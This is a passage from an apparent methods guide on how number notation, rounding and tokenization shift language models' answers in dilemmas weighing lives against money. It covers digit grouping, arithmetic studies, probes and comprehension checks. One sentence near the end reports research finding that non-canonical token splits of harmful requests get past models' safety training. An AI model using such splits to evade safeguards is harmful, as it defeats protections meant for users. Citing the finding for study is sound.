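If the researcher instead measures an indifference point of 5.9 billion dollars with the 1,500 version, it is 6.3 per cent below the expected figure. The change in amount can't explain that gap, so unless it is random noise, the form of the number must have caused it. Dividing the indifference point by the number of deaths in the prompt corrects for the change in amount, and gives a trade-off rate of 3.93 million dollars per life instead of 4.2 million.

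This reasoning assumes that value is proportional to the number of lives, and an error in that assumption matters much more for 1,000 than for 1,500. The value a model assigns to each extra life might fall as the total grows. If value is proportional to the number of lives raised to the power 0.8, the indifference point for 1,000 deaths falls by 27 per cent instead of 33. A researcher who assumed proportionality would find a rate per life 8 per cent higher than expected and wrongly attribute the difference to the round number. For 1,500, the same change in assumption lowers the expected rise only from 1.1 to 0.9 per cent.

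Adding a version with 1,517 deaths makes the test more reliable. Since 1,483 and 1,517 are equally far from 1,500, a model that responds only to the amount should have an indifference point for 1,500 about halfway between its indifference points for the other two, whether or not value is proportional to the amount. If the indifference point for 1,500 falls clearly outside that range, the number's round form is the likely reason.

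### An error or a sensible response?

A 6.3 per cent shift could be an error. The stakes in the two versions are almost equal, yet the version with more lives produced the lower price. A ministry that relied on the model would undervalue a programme because someone had rounded a figure.

Even if we charitably assume the model treated the round number as a rough estimate, that alone would justify very little difference in its answer. If 1,500 could mean anything from 1,450 to 1,549 deaths, all equally likely, the average is 1,499.5. Someone who values every life equally should pay practically the same as for exactly 1,500.

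Vagueness lowers the best estimate only if lower values are more likely than higher ones. Small disasters are more common than large ones, so suppose that the probability of a toll is inversely proportional to its size, which makes a toll of 500 twice as likely as a toll of 1,000. The table shows what a reader should conclude from a rounded figure under this assumption.

| Figure | Rounded to the nearest | Possible values | Best estimate |
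|---|---|---|---|
| 1,500 | 100 | 1,450 to 1,549 | 1,499 |
| 1,500 | 500 | 1,250 to 1,749 | 1,486 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 500 to 1,499 | 910 |

Even with rounding to the nearest 500, the reader should lower the estimate by only about 1 per cent. Rounding to the nearest thousand could justify lowering it by 9 per cent. Rounding alone therefore cannot explain a shift of 6.3 per cent for 1,500. Justifying it would require another reason for doubt, such as a suspicion that whoever supplied the figure had guessed or exaggerated. That suspicion could be reasonable if the figure came from an anonymous leaflet, but it is harder to defend when the dilemma stipulates the number of deaths, because there is then no source to doubt.

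### Adding "exactly" or "about"

A researcher can test whether implied precision causes the shift by stating the precision outright. The researcher adds "exactly" to both versions of the prompt, then replaces it with "about", and compares the results with those for the plain figures. The invented trade-off rates below, in millions of dollars per life, show how two models might respond.

| Wording | Model A: 1,483 | Model A: 1,500 | Model B: 1,483 | Model B: 1,500 |
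|---|---|---|---|---|
| No added word | 4.20 | 3.90 | 4.20 | 3.90 |
| "Exactly" | 4.20 | 4.18 | 4.20 | 3.90 |
| "About" | 3.92 | 3.90 | 3.90 | 3.62 |

With the plain figures, both models pay about 7 per cent less per life when the number is round. In Model A, "exactly" almost closes the gap by raising the rate for 1,500, and "about" closes it by lowering the rate for 1,483, as expected if the model had been treating the plain 1,500 as approximate. In Model B the gap remains with both words, so implied precision probably isn't the cause, and the researcher has to look for another, such as a difference in the tokens. The same test works for two notations of the same number, by comparing "exactly 4.2 billion dollars" with "exactly 4,200,000,000 dollars".

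But the added words can have their own effects. Mühlenbernd (2026), in *Social Meaning in Large Language Models*, compared models' impressions of people who said a bicycle cost "$500" or "about $500", and tested five similar scenarios. In the human study he used as a benchmark, 371 participants rated speakers who left out "about" as more competent, knowledgeable and helpful, but also more pedantic. For most of these qualities, the advantage was greater in settings that called for precision, such as an insurance claim, than in a chat with a friend.

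GPT-4o-mini, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro reproduced the direction of every effect that was significant in people, but not always its size. With the plain instructions, the models' effects differed from the human effects by an average of 39 per cent of the human size for GPT-4o-mini, 54 per cent for Claude Sonnet 4 and 148 per cent for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Gemini's error came mostly from exaggerating the effects. Asking the models to consider what the speaker might know and want reduced the error to 31 per cent for Claude and 85 per cent for Gemini, but barely changed GPT-4o-mini's.

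Government briefings are expected to be precise, so "about 1,483 deaths" may seem careless and lead a model to treat the rest of the briefing as less reliable. "Exactly 1,500 deaths" could have the same effect, because such a neat total looks like a coincidence. Comparing the entries in each column of the table helps catch these side effects. If "exactly" changes the rate for 1,483, which already sounded exact, the word has some effect besides removing the halo. The researcher can then try a neutral sentence, such as "All figures in this question are exact counts", at the same point in every version.

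## How each notation is split into tokens

In the invented example above, Model B's gap remained even when the prompt said "exactly". One possible cause of a gap like this is a difference in tokens. Two notations of a million, such as "1,000,000" and "one million", may have no token in common, whereas "1,000,000" and "100,000" can share most of theirs.

### From characters to tokens

Developers build most tokenizers with byte pair encoding. This method starts with single characters, merges the most frequent adjacent pair in a large body of text into a new token, and repeats until its list of tokens, called the vocabulary, is full. The finished tokenizer applies the same merges in the same order to new text, so a given text always produces the same tokens.

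This suits words, because the common ones soon get their own tokens, but the results for numbers were haphazard. *Tokenization counts* (Singh and Strouse, 2024) points out that a number like 710 could get its own token while 711 did not. *Right to Left Integer Tokenization* (Buckley, 2024) reports that in GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, the numbers with their own tokens included 10000 and the years from 1930 to 2020.

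Most later developers have used one of two rules. The first makes every digit a separate token, which requires 10 tokens in the vocabulary. The second gives every string of one, two or three digits its own token, which requires 1,110 (10 + 100 + 1,000). *Value-Aware Numerical Representations for Transformer Language Models* (2026) lists Google's PaLM, the early Llama models and Qwen under the single-digit rule, and newer Llama models and OpenAI's latest open models under the three-digit rule.

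Under the single-digit rule, 1000000 becomes seven tokens. A tokenizer with three-digit tokens usually groups digits from the left, so it splits 1000000 into the tokens 100 / 000 / 0. *Broken Tokens?* (Zheng, Liu and colleagues, 2025) uses this example for Llama 3.1. The number 100000 becomes 100 / 000, so the two token sequences differ only by the final 0.

Commas change how digits are grouped. No token in these vocabularies combines digits with a comma, so 1,000,000 splits into 1 / , / 000 / , / 000. This groups the digits from the right, as a person would read them.

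The table applies the two rules to a million in six notations, using the public tokenizers of GPT-4 and Gemma 3, an open model from Google. The rows with number words are based on the assumption that each common English word has its own token. Researchers can check this assumption, and how every other string in a study is split, by pasting the text into a public tool such as Tiktokenizer.

| Notation | GPT-4 (up to three digits per token) | Gemma 3 (one digit per token) |
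|---|---|---|
| 1000000 | 100 / 000 / 0 | 1 / 0 / 0 / 0 / 0 / 0 / 0 |
| 1,000,000 | 1 / , / 000 / , / 000 | 1 / , / 0 / 0 / 0 / , / 0 / 0 / 0 |
| one million | one / million | one / million |
| 1 million | 1 / million | 1 / million |
| 10^6 | 10 / ^ / 6 | 1 / 0 / ^ / 6 |
| 1e6 | 1 / e / 6 | 1 / e / 6 |

The notations also put the size of the number in different places. In "4.2 billion", one word carries it. In 4.2 × 10^9, it depends on the last token. In plain digits no single token carries it. As *A Triadic Suffix Tokenization Scheme for Numerical Reasoning* (2026) notes, a model has to work out from position whether the token 123 stands for 123, for 123,000 or for 123,000,000. With groups from the left, the health programme's 4200000000 dollars becomes 420 / 000 / 000 / 0, and a tenth of that cost, 420000000, becomes 420 / 000 / 000. A model that lost track of the last token would think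 the programme ten times cheaper than it is. (Whether models actually make this mistake is a matter for a comprehension check.)

One advantage of grouping from the left is that the fourth digit of a long number is always in the second token, whereas with groups from the right its position depends on the number's length. *IGC* (2025) relied on this regularity when adding a calculator module to Llama 3.1 8B. A version that aligned numbers from the right did much worse or failed to train. But the researchers designed the module around Llama's existing tokens, so the result doesn't show that a model trained with groups from the right would have the same trouble.

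The scheme also affects how a model writes a number. A Llama 3 model asked for 347 + 231 has to produce 578 in a single step, because 578 is one token. A Gemma 2 model can produce the 5 first and leave the rest of the calculation for later steps, as *Modular Arithmetic* (2025) explains. This difference matters only in studies that ask the model to answer with a number instead of a letter.

### The comma experiment

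The idea that digit grouping affects a model's answers comes largely from Singh and Strouse. They asked the March 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to add two numbers of seven to nine digits each. Both models group digits in threes from the left. OpenAI's interface accepted only text, not tokens, so the researchers used commas to force grouping from the right. The main test had 90 problems, ten for each combination of lengths, and each prompt began with up to eight solved examples in the same format.

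With eight examples, GPT-3.5 solved 75.6 per cent of the problems without commas and 97.8 per cent with them. GPT-4's score rose from 84.4 to 98.9 per cent.

Commas are also the normal way to write large numbers, so the models might have done better because the text was familiar. Singh and Strouse therefore replaced the commas with spaces, full stops, dollar signs or hash signs. GPT-3.5 did about as well with 8#302#080 as with 8,302,080, although hardly anyone writes numbers with hash signs. The extra tokens might also have helped by giving the model more steps in which to compute. To test this, they put separators at the left-hand boundaries and, separately, padded the problem with spaces. Neither change restored the accuracy.

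The errors are stronger evidence than the averages. The researchers wrote 1,300 more problems that also controlled the length of the answer. When the sum had as many digits as one of the numbers being added, GPT-3.5 did well with either grouping. When the sum was longer than both numbers, its accuracy without commas was 8.25 per cent.

| | Groups from the left | Groups from the right |
|---|---|---|
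| First number | 830 / 208 / 0 | 8 / 302 / 080 |
| Second number | 352 / 945 / 6 | 3 / 529 / 456 |
| Sum | 118 / 315 / 36 | 11 / 831 / 536 |

On the right, each token of the sum comes from the two tokens above it, plus any carry. On the left, the extra digit in the sum shifts its token boundaries out of line with those above. The second token, 315, takes its first digit from the first pair of tokens and its other two from the second pair. That first digit is the fourth digit of the sum. Whenever GPT-3.5 gave a wrong answer of the right length to a problem like this, it got the first three digits right and the fourth wrong. Additional carries make a sum harder for people but had no clear effect on GPT-3.5.

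When the examples showed the model how to copy out the sum with commas before answering, it did nearly as well as when the sum was given with commas. Putting commas only in the answer helped much less. So the model could convert between the groupings, but apparently only when it wrote the conversion down.

The effect was just as strong in later versions of GPT-3.5. It was weaker in the June 2023 version of GPT-4 and stronger again in GPT-4 Turbo, which the researchers presumed to be a smaller model. They concluded that larger models are better at overcoming the effects of their tokenizer.

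### Evidence from newer models

Buckley repeated the test in 2024 with 300 sums per model. Commas raised the accuracy of Llama 3 70B from 68 to 98 per cent, and that of GPT-4o from 94 to 98.3. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 100 per cent without commas. Anthropic had not published its tokenizer, so Buckley asked Claude 3 to copy out "1000" and capped the reply. The reply was "1" with a cap of two tokens and "1000" with a cap of three. One of the three tokens seems to be an invisible marker before the number. A model that grouped digits from the left would have produced "100" first, so Claude 3 must group from the right.

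Buckley expected all future models to group digits from the right, but GPT-5 still groups them in threes from the left. Bie, Dick and colleagues (2026), in *AI-rithmetic*, confirmed this from OpenAI's public code. For closed models, they used the companies' token counters. In Gemini 2.5, each extra digit added one token, which implies that the model splits numbers into single digits, and Reddy and colleagues also show it splitting every digit. (Buckley had listed the older Gemini 1.5 Pro as grouping in threes.) In Claude Opus 4.1, a number with d digits took d/3 tokens, rounded up. This shows that the model groups digits in threes, but not from which end, since 1 / 000 and 100 / 0 are both two tokens.

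Bie and colleagues then gave each model 100 additions at every length from 1 to 100 digits and asked for just the answer. Without a calculator tool, every model's accuracy fell well below 100 per cent as the numbers grew longer. GPT-5's accuracy was also significantly higher when the number of digits was a multiple of three, which is when the tokenizer leaves no one-digit or two-digit token at the end. This pattern is clearest for long numbers.

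Many of the errors came from misalignment, in which the model in effect shifted one number sideways before adding. For 555555 + 123456, an answer that begins 567900 suggests that the model added 5555550 to 123456. The researchers counted an error as misalignment only if at least the first six digits matched a shifted sum, which would rarely happen by chance. The shift was nearly always one digit for the Gemini and Gemma models, and most often three for GPT-4o and Claude Opus 4.1. In each case the shift matches the width of one token, which is hard to explain unless the models work with tokens as units.

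The rate of misalignment errors followed a three-digit cycle in GPT-5, GPT-4o and Claude Opus 4.1, but not in the models with single-digit tokens. However, most of Claude Opus 4.1's errors were failures to carry correctly, which appeared largely at random. The single-digit models tended to make more misalignment errors overall, so uneven tokens may only reduce an advantage that longer tokens otherwise have.

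This makes it hard to name a best scheme. *Value-Aware Numerical Representations for Transformer Language Models* cites controlled experiments in which splitting numbers into single digits gave the most accurate arithmetic. But Reddy and colleagues found that accuracy fell as the number of tokens per digit rose, and Gemini 2.5 Pro did especially badly on their formatted numbers.

Their results also show that token splits don't fully explain accuracy. GPT-4o splits 922,436.38 into 922 / , / 436 / . / 38, and the continental form 922.436,38 into 922 / . / 436 / , / 38. The boundaries and digit tokens are the same, yet the continental form was the hardest of the six formats in the study. After an adjustment for tokens per digit, its odds of a correct answer were about a tenth of those for the American form. Reddy and colleagues suggest that groups of digits separated by full stops appear in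 training text mostly as internet addresses, which aren't used in arithmetic. If so, a notation can hurt a model's performance because of where it usually appears, even when the split is the same.

Tokenizers also change between versions of a model. Anthropic's launch announcement, *Claude Opus 4.7*, disclosed an updated tokenizer. In April 2026, software developer Simon Willison compared it with the previous one and found that an input that had taken 5,039 tokens now took 7,335. *ctok*, an unofficial program that reconstructs Claude's token counts, covers Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8, Sonnet 5 and Fable 5. It groups digits in threes from the right, so 12345 becomes 12 / 345. But its documentation warns that Claude's token boundaries are not visible, so a program can match every count and still place some boundaries incorrectly.

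The new Claude tokenizer seems to break up ordinary words more often than the old one. In *ctok*'s reconstruction, "hello" is one token for the older models and two for the newer ones. Number words may also be broken up more often, so researchers comparing two generations of Claude should recount the tokens for every notation.

### Changing only the split

In the comma experiment, adding a comma changes the text as well as how the digits are grouped. The experiment's controls reduce this problem but cannot remove it. The cleaner test is to keep the characters the same and change only how they are split into tokens.

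This is possible because the vocabulary allows more splits than the tokenizer uses. The tokens 1, 000 and 000 spell 1000000, and so do 100, 000 and 0. The split the tokenizer produces is called canonical, and any other split of the same text into valid tokens is called non-canonical. If every string of up to three digits is a token, a seven-digit number has 44 possible splits, of which 43 are non-canonical.

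*Language Models are not Equally Robust to Non-Canonical Tokenization across Languages* (Ghosh and Jyothi, 2026) formally defines invariance to tokenization. For a text x, let T(x) be the set of all token sequences that decode to exactly x. A model f is invariant to tokenization if f(t₁) ≈ f(t₂) for any two sequences t₁ and t₂ in T(x). Since both sequences decode to the same characters, a consistent difference between the outputs must come from the split. Changing the notation can't isolate the effect of the split this well, because it also changes the characters.

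Zheng and colleagues ran the test on 20 benchmarks with three open models, each with 7 or 8 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training). They split the whole prompt into finer pieces at random in one condition and into single characters in another. The table shows how much of its normal performance each model kept on average.

| Model | Random split | Single characters |
|---|---|---|
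| Qwen 2.5 7B | 93.4% | 90.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 87.7% | 79.4% |
| OLMo 2 7B | 73.1% | 62.0% |

None of the three models had learned from text split in these ways, so their performance is surprisingly robust, and the models that were better to begin with lost less. The losses can still be large enough to matter, because a model that keeps 88 per cent of its performance has changed many of its answers, and anyone studying trade-offs would need to know which ones.

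An unusual split can improve arithmetic. Zheng and colleagues tested Llama 3.1 8B on 1,000 additions and subtractions with ten-digit numbers. It solved 36.5 per cent when the digits were grouped from the left, as they normally are for this model, and 70.2 per cent when they were grouped from the right. The characters were the same in both cases, and the model received no further training. This is the best evidence that the grouping itself caused much of what Singh and Strouse saw, although it comes from one small model.

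One limitation of this method is that an unusual split may look like a spelling mistake to the model. Zheng and colleagues showed Llama 3.1 a misspelled word next to a correctly spelled word with a non-canonical split, and asked which was misspelled. The version trained to follow instructions was right 55.8 per cent of the time, where guessing would give 50, yet it could repeat the oddly split words correctly in 92 per cent of cases. It seems to have recognised the words but also treated them as misspelled. A model might give less weight to a badly typed briefing, so a changed choice after a random split could be a response to apparent errors. The arithmetic result is harder to explain this way, because apparent errors are unlikely to make a model better at sums.

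Ghosh and Jyothi extended the work to 27 languages and six tasks. Splitting text at random cut performance by an average of 23.7 per cent in Llama 3.1 8B, 11.4 per cent in Qwen3 8B and 9.9 per cent in Gemma 3 12B. Splitting it into single characters cut performance by 41.0, 16.1 and 20.9 per cent respectively. Performance fell comparatively little in English. The models were most sensitive in languages whose words the tokenizer already breaks into many pieces. In English, too, they were more likely to answer a question wrongly when its words were more fragmented. Further training on varied splits reduced the problem, even when all the training text was in English.

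Zheng and colleagues found that models kept less of their performance on multiple-choice questions than on questions with short written answers. They suggest that a model recovers when it writes a longer answer because it is soon reading its own normally split text. Ghosh and Jyothi instead found multiple-choice questions more robust. The studies used different tasks and languages, so neither result reliably predicts how models would handle a dilemma with options A and B.

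### From sums to trade-offs

These experiments measured accuracy on tasks with right or wrong answers, such as sums, school questions and reading tasks. None tested how a model weighs lives against money. Addition is also an unusually strict test of how a model handles digits, because one wrong digit in eight makes a sum wrong. In the dilemma, misreading 4,200,000,000 dollars as 4,201,000,000 would give a model little reason to change its choice about the health programme. The misaligned boundaries that caused GPT-3.5 to fail arise between two numbers and their total, and the dilemma doesn't require a total. The gains from regrouping digits in arithmetic therefore provide little evidence of how large a notation shift to expect.

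There is some evidence that the way text is split into tokens can change what a model agrees to do. Ghosh and Jyothi describe work by Geh and colleagues (2025), who found non-canonical splits of harmful requests that got past models' safety training although the text stayed the same. Geh and colleagues deliberately chose splits that would do this, so their result doesn't show that an ordinary change from 4200000000 to 4,200,000,000 would have a comparable effect.

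Researchers generally need a model's own files to control how it splits a number into tokens. Those files are available for open models such as Llama, Qwen and Gemma, but companies that sell access to closed models usually accept only text and tokenize it themselves. With closed models, researchers have to use separators to change the split, which also changes the characters. Separators don't regroup the digits in a model that gives each digit its own token. Gemini 2.5, for example, receives the same seven digit tokens for 1000000 and 1,000,000, with two commas added in the second case, so a shift between these notations in that model would need an explanation other than digit grouping.

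Number words are harder still to test this way. Changing 1000000 to "one million" replaces every token, but it also makes the amount sound more conversational and perhaps less exact, and expresses the number's size with a word. Any of these differences could have contributed when models in *TokSuite* did worse with "fifteen" than with 15. A researcher with an open model can split "million" into tokens in several ways and see whether the model's choice changes, but splitting the words differently doesn't turn them into digits.

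## Checking that the model reads the same amount in every notation

Different notations can turn the same amount into very different sets of tokens, and a model may not read them all correctly. A researcher can check this without knowing anything about the tokenizer by asking the model a separate question about the amount, one with a right answer. This comprehension check can expose a misread amount before anyone reports the result as a preference.

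### Three questions about one amount

The table shows three checks for the cost of the health programme, along with the answers that would reveal a misread exponent.

| Check | Question | Right answer | Answer if the model reads 10^9 as 10^8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restate | Write 4.2 × 10^9 in plain digits. | 4200000000 | 420000000 |
| Compare | Which is larger, 4.2 × 10^9 or 3,900,000,000? | 4.2 × 10^9 | 3,900,000,000 |
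| Calculate | A programme costs 4.2 × 10^9 dollars and saves 1,000 lives. What does it cost per life? | 4,200,000 dollars | 420,000 dollars |

Asking the model to rewrite the amount in plain digits catches misread exponents, misread scale words such as "billion" and miscounted zeros, and a wrong answer shows how large the mistake is. This can't test an amount already in plain digits, because the model only has to copy it. A model might also read the amount correctly but drop a zero when writing a ten-digit number.

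Asking which of two amounts is larger helps identify a model that can convert between notations but can't reliably compare amounts. The model doesn't have to convert anything in its reply, so errors in writing numbers hardly affect the result. But a guess is right half the time, so the researcher needs to test many pairs, each in both orders.

The calculation identifies a model that can repeat an amount but can't work with it. It is the check most similar to the dilemma, where a careful adviser would probably want to know the cost per life. A wrong answer may only mean that the model is bad at division, so the researcher should ask the same question in plain digits and count only the errors beyond those the model makes there.

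All three checks should use the same settings as the dilemma. A model that can reason at length during the check but must answer the dilemma with one letter could pass the check and still misread the dilemma. The checks should also run in a separate conversation from the dilemma. If a model has just restated the amount in digits, both notations are in its context when it reads the dilemma, and the shift the researcher is looking for may disappear.

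### Calculating with rewritten numbers

Atta-Duncan's word problems are a large-scale version of the calculation check. He generated 3,600 problems of six types, such as adding two volumes or finding the total length of several boards, and rewrote their numbers to produce 8,600 prompts in all. Five open systems answered them: Alibaba's Qwen3.5 with 4 billion parameters, two compressed versions of Qwen3.5 with 9 billion, OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B and Mistral Small 4. With the numbers as first written, the systems got between 96.9 and 99.6 per cent of the problems right. The share they got right in every version was lower, between 84.8 and 98.1 per cent.

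The systems scored between 99.7 and 100 per cent on number words, with six errors in 5,000 answers. However, every word stood for a whole number from two to twelve. To read "four billion two hundred million", a model has to combine several words, including two scale words, so a perfect score on "eleven boards" is very weak evidence that it can read large sums of money.

Scientific notation appeared in 1,000 problems about adding large volumes. The next table shows the percentage of correct answers, except in the fourth column, which shows the number of replies cut off at the length limit.

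| System | Digits | Scientific notation, first parser | Scientific notation, corrected parser | Unfinished replies | Corrected score, finished replies only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 4B | 100.0 | 34.7 | 98.5 | 13 | 99.8 |
| Qwen3.5 9B (4-bit) | 99.8 | 14.5 | 90.2 | 85 | 98.6 |
| Qwen3.5 9B (8-bit) | 99.9 | 22.6 | 88.6 | 110 | 99.6 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 99.7 | 1.7 | 98.8 | 0 | 98.8 |
| Mistral Small 4 | 99.6 | 0.5 | 99.6 | 0 | 99.6 |

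The very low scores in the second column come mostly from the parser fault described earlier. Once Atta-Duncan accepted the ordinary forms of scientific notation, every system scored at least 88.6 per cent, and Mistral Small 4 scored the same as it had with digits.

Most of the remaining gap comes from replies that were cut off before they reached the answer. The Qwen systems could write at most 1,024 tokens, and the answer came on the last line. The median reply from the 8-bit version of Qwen3.5 9B was 190 tokens long on the original problems and about 520 with scientific notation, so many more replies hit the limit. Counting only the finished replies raises its score to 99.6 per cent. That figure may be too high, because the problems with unfinished replies may have been harder. Only a rerun with a higher limit could settle this. In a dilemma study that lets models reason before they choose,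 a notation that leads to longer reasoning could also lose more answers.

Of the 5,000 answers to problems in scientific notation, only 31 gave a readable but wrong number, and only two of those were off by an exact power of ten. The systems must therefore rarely have misread an exponent, at least in the replies they finished. Rewriting decimals as fractions, such as 0.5 as 1/2, did more harm, lowering scores by 6 to 8 percentage points for the three Qwen systems and by about 9 for Mistral Small 4. This could matter for dilemmas that state probabilities.

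Mistral Small 4 also did badly when the problem gave lengths or volumes in a smaller unit than the answer required. Its score fell from 98.0 to 69.9 per cent, while the other four systems stayed above 97. Of its 301 wrong answers, 265 were off by a factor of exactly 10, 100 or 1,000. The replies were otherwise well formed, so a parser alone would not have caught the errors.

Accuracy varied greatly with the type of problem. With converted units, Mistral Small 4 correctly solved 98 per cent of the problems about combining two volumes, but only 44 per cent of those about repeated lengths. A researcher who tested only volumes would have concluded that it converts units well. A comprehension check should therefore resemble the dilemma as closely as possible.

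Atta-Duncan's comparison of paraphrases with rewritten quantities, mentioned earlier, tested whether disagreement between versions can warn of errors when there is no answer key, as in a dilemma. When the quantities were rewritten, a system's three answers differed in 122 cases, but the answer it would have settled on was wrong in only one. In the other 121, the system had usually answered one version incorrectly and the other two correctly.

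Disagreement was therefore an unreliable sign that the final answer was wrong. Some of these false alarms would still be useful in a notation study, where the researcher wants to find even a single misread version. The test was limited because it left out scientific notation and number words, and the systems made so few errors on the problems tested that there was little to detect.

### Restating an amount without being able to use it

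Reddy and colleagues tested both restating and calculating, using 20 scripts that have their own symbols for the digits, such as Devanagari, which is used to write Hindi. They asked four large models to convert 30 numbers from each script into ordinary digits. Claude Sonnet 4.5 converted every number correctly in 18 of the 20 scripts, GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 70B in 16, and Gemini 2.5 Pro in 13.

When the same models did arithmetic in these scripts, their accuracy was on average 66 to 87 per cent lower than with ordinary digits. The models could evidently read many of the numbers they failed to calculate with. But the arithmetic task also required the answer in the same script, so some of the drop in accuracy may have come from writing numbers rather than reading them.

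Telling a model the name of the script made no noticeable difference. Translating the word for the operation, such as "plus", into a language that uses the script helped, and listing each symbol next to the ordinary digit it stands for helped most. This matches the earlier results for regional separators, where worked examples helped but hints did not. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, the examples almost eliminated answers in the wrong format, and most of the remaining errors were in arithmetic.

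If these results carry over to scientific notation, adding "costs are in scientific notation" to a dilemma probably won't prevent misreading. Worked examples might, but a comprehension check that includes them would measure how well the model reads with help it won't have in the dilemma. Writing "4.2 × 10^9 dollars, which is 4,200,000,000 dollars" would be the equivalent of the list of symbols. It should prevent most misreadings, but it would also remove the difference in notation that the researcher wants to study.

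### Comparing amounts across notations

The models tested in *LLMs Know More About Numbers than They Can Say* made errors only when a pair of numbers mixed digits with scientific notation. On these pairs, GPT-4.1 scored 94.19 per cent, GPT-4.1-mini scored 92.12 per cent, and the seven small open models scored between 50 and 70 per cent.

Some of the low scores have little to do with how well the models read numbers. The prompt included one worked example, in which the larger number came second, and Llama 2 7B and Mistral 7B almost always answered with the second number. Swapping the two numbers in the example made Llama 2 answer only with the first. It had copied the position of the answer instead of comparing the amounts. All the models improved with more examples, up to about five.

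The models still had the most trouble with numbers close in size. When two numbers differed by less than about 7 per cent, the small models were near chance even with several examples, and the two GPT models scored between 75 and 85 per cent. A comparison check should therefore include some close pairs, since a model that can tell 4.2 × 10^9 from 30,000 may not be able to tell it from 4,100,000,000. Newer models that reason before they answer may have much less trouble.

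In *Weber's Law in Transformer Magnitude Representations*, Cacioli (2026) asked small models which of two amounts written in words was larger, such as "three dozen" or "twenty-eight". Llama 3 8B was right 78.5 per cent of the time, Mistral 7B 74.8 per cent and Qwen 2.5 7B 83.9 per cent.

His control questions used ordinary digits. Llama 3 scored 99.9 per cent on them, but Mistral scored exactly 50 per cent because it favoured one answer position, although its score on digit comparisons in another part of the study was near-perfect. Position bias can therefore distort a check that asks for A or B, just as it can distort a dilemma in that format, even when the model can read both numbers.

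### What a probe can find

A model that gives the wrong answer may still have registered the amount. To look for it, researchers use a probe, a simple statistical model trained to read a quantity from a language model's internal activations, the numbers that the model computes as it processes text. *LLMs Know More About Numbers than They Can Say* describes the procedure for the seven open models:

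1. The researchers give the model a question that contains two numbers, and record the activations at the last token of each number. In a typical model of this size, this is a list h of 4,096 values.
2. They find weights w and a constant b so that w · h + b comes as close as possible to the logarithm of the number in base 2, in which each step of 1 is a doubling. For 570, the target is about 9.15.
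3. They test the weights on numbers that played no part in the fitting.

In Mistral 7B, the probe's median error was about 2.3 per cent, or 13 for a number like 570. It rose to about 19 per cent for numbers in real scientific papers. Another kind of probe used the activations at the end of the question to predict which of the two numbers was larger. The table compares its accuracy with that of the models' own answers, in per cent, before and after further training.

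| Model | Model's answers | Probe | Answers after training | Answers after training with a probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama 8B | 57.8 | 95.6 | 86.7 | 89.7 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen 7B | 64.2 | 97.4 | 84.1 | 95.2 |
| Llama 2 7B | 50.8 | 98.4 | 94.4 | 94.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 55.1 | 94.8 | 96.4 | 95.8 |
| Mistral 7B | 50.0 | 96.4 | 95.7 | 99.3 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 53.4 | 93.5 | 87.8 | 90.3 |
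| Qwen3 8B | 70.0 | 98.9 | 96.2 | 99.0 |

A probe could rank 96 per cent of the pairs correctly from Mistral 7B's activations, yet the model's own answers were no better than guesses. So finding an amount in the activations does not show that the model uses it. The probe is a separate program that the researchers trained to find the amount, and the model may not use the same information when it answers. The researchers acknowledge this limit and note that they did not test whether altering the activations changed the answers.

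Probes can also fit a small set of numbers too easily, which is why the test on fresh numbers matters. Cacioli fitted a probe with 4,096 adjustable weights to activations for only 26 numbers. Because it had far more weights than numbers to fit, the probe fitted perfectly at every layer of the model (each layer is a stage of its computation), so the fit could not show where the model represents size.

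Even a good probe may work for only one notation. The researchers fitted a probe to Mistral 7B's activations for ordinary decimals. When they applied it to scientific notation, it explained 56 per cent of the variation in size. A probe fitted to scientific notation explained 34 per cent when applied to decimals, and one fitted to both notations explained more than 99.8 per cent. The model's activations for the two notations therefore have something in common but aren't interchangeable. If a probe fitted only to digits fails on 4.2 × 10^9, the model may still have read the amount correctly.

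Further training on 8,000 mixed pairs raised the average accuracy of the models' answers from 57.3 to 91.6 per cent. The researchers then repeated the training with a second goal, which rewarded the model when a probe could identify the larger number from its activations. This raised the average to 94.8 per cent, with gains in six of the seven models and a slight fall in Llama 3.1. They take this as evidence that better internal representations lead to better answers. The result supports this conclusion but doesn't establish it, because the second goal could also have changed other parts of the computation. The training covered only comparisons, so it's unclear whether the trained models would treat the notations alike in a dilemma.

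Changing the activations directly is a stronger test. Cacioli found the direction in Llama 3's activations that corresponds to larger numbers, and pushed the activations along it while the model compared amounts. At an early layer, this changed the probability of an answer by an average of 2.8 percentage points, about four times as much as pushing in random directions. At a later layer, where the activations reflected size most clearly, it had barely more effect than a random push. The model apparently didn't rely on the clearest representation of an amount, though Cacioli tested only one direction at each layer and could have missed others.

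### Numbers and scale words

*Language Models Compare Quantities Using Number-specific and Unit-specific Heuristics* provides direct evidence that, when models compare lengths or weights, they rely on which quantity has the bigger number and which has the bigger unit instead of on the exact amounts. It tested seven open models from the Qwen3 and Olmo3 families. They were accurate when two quantities were far apart and much less accurate when the quantities were within a factor of about 1.6. When quantities this close have different units, the one with the bigger number has the smaller unit, so the two cues favor different answers.

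The researchers then identified the part of the activations that tracked the difference between the numbers and the part that tracked the difference between the units, and replaced each with the corresponding part from a different question. The answers changed as expected from the new cues, and more reliably than when the researchers swapped the parts that tracked each length on a common scale. This showed that the cues influenced the answers, which a probe alone could not have done.

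Amounts in mixed form have a similar structure. In "4.2 billion", 4.2 is the number and "billion" sets the scale, much as "km" does in 4.2 km. A model that tallies number and scale separately could have trouble comparing 950 million with 1.1 billion, because the smaller amount has the much larger number. Scientific notation can create the same conflict, as in 9.5 × 10^8 and 1.1 × 10^9. Applying the finding to these notations is an inference, because the study used only physical units and ordinary decimals.

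A researcher can test whether mixing "million" and "billion" causes errors by adding pairs such as 950 million and 1.1 billion to the comparison check. If a model picks 950 million as the larger number but ranks 950,000,000 and 1,100,000,000 correctly, the mixed form is causing the error. Costs on either side of a billion would then be a bad choice for the dilemma, because the model might treat the more expensive programme as the cheaper one.

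### A quantity or a string of characters

The digits 911 can stand for a quantity or for an emergency telephone number, whose size means nothing. Language models learn from text that contains both uses. *What is a Number, That a Large Language Model May Know It?* (Marjieh, Veselovsky and colleagues, 2025) investigated whether models distinguish between the two. Six models rated the similarity of every pair of whole numbers from 0 to 999, and the paper compared the ratings with two measures of distance.

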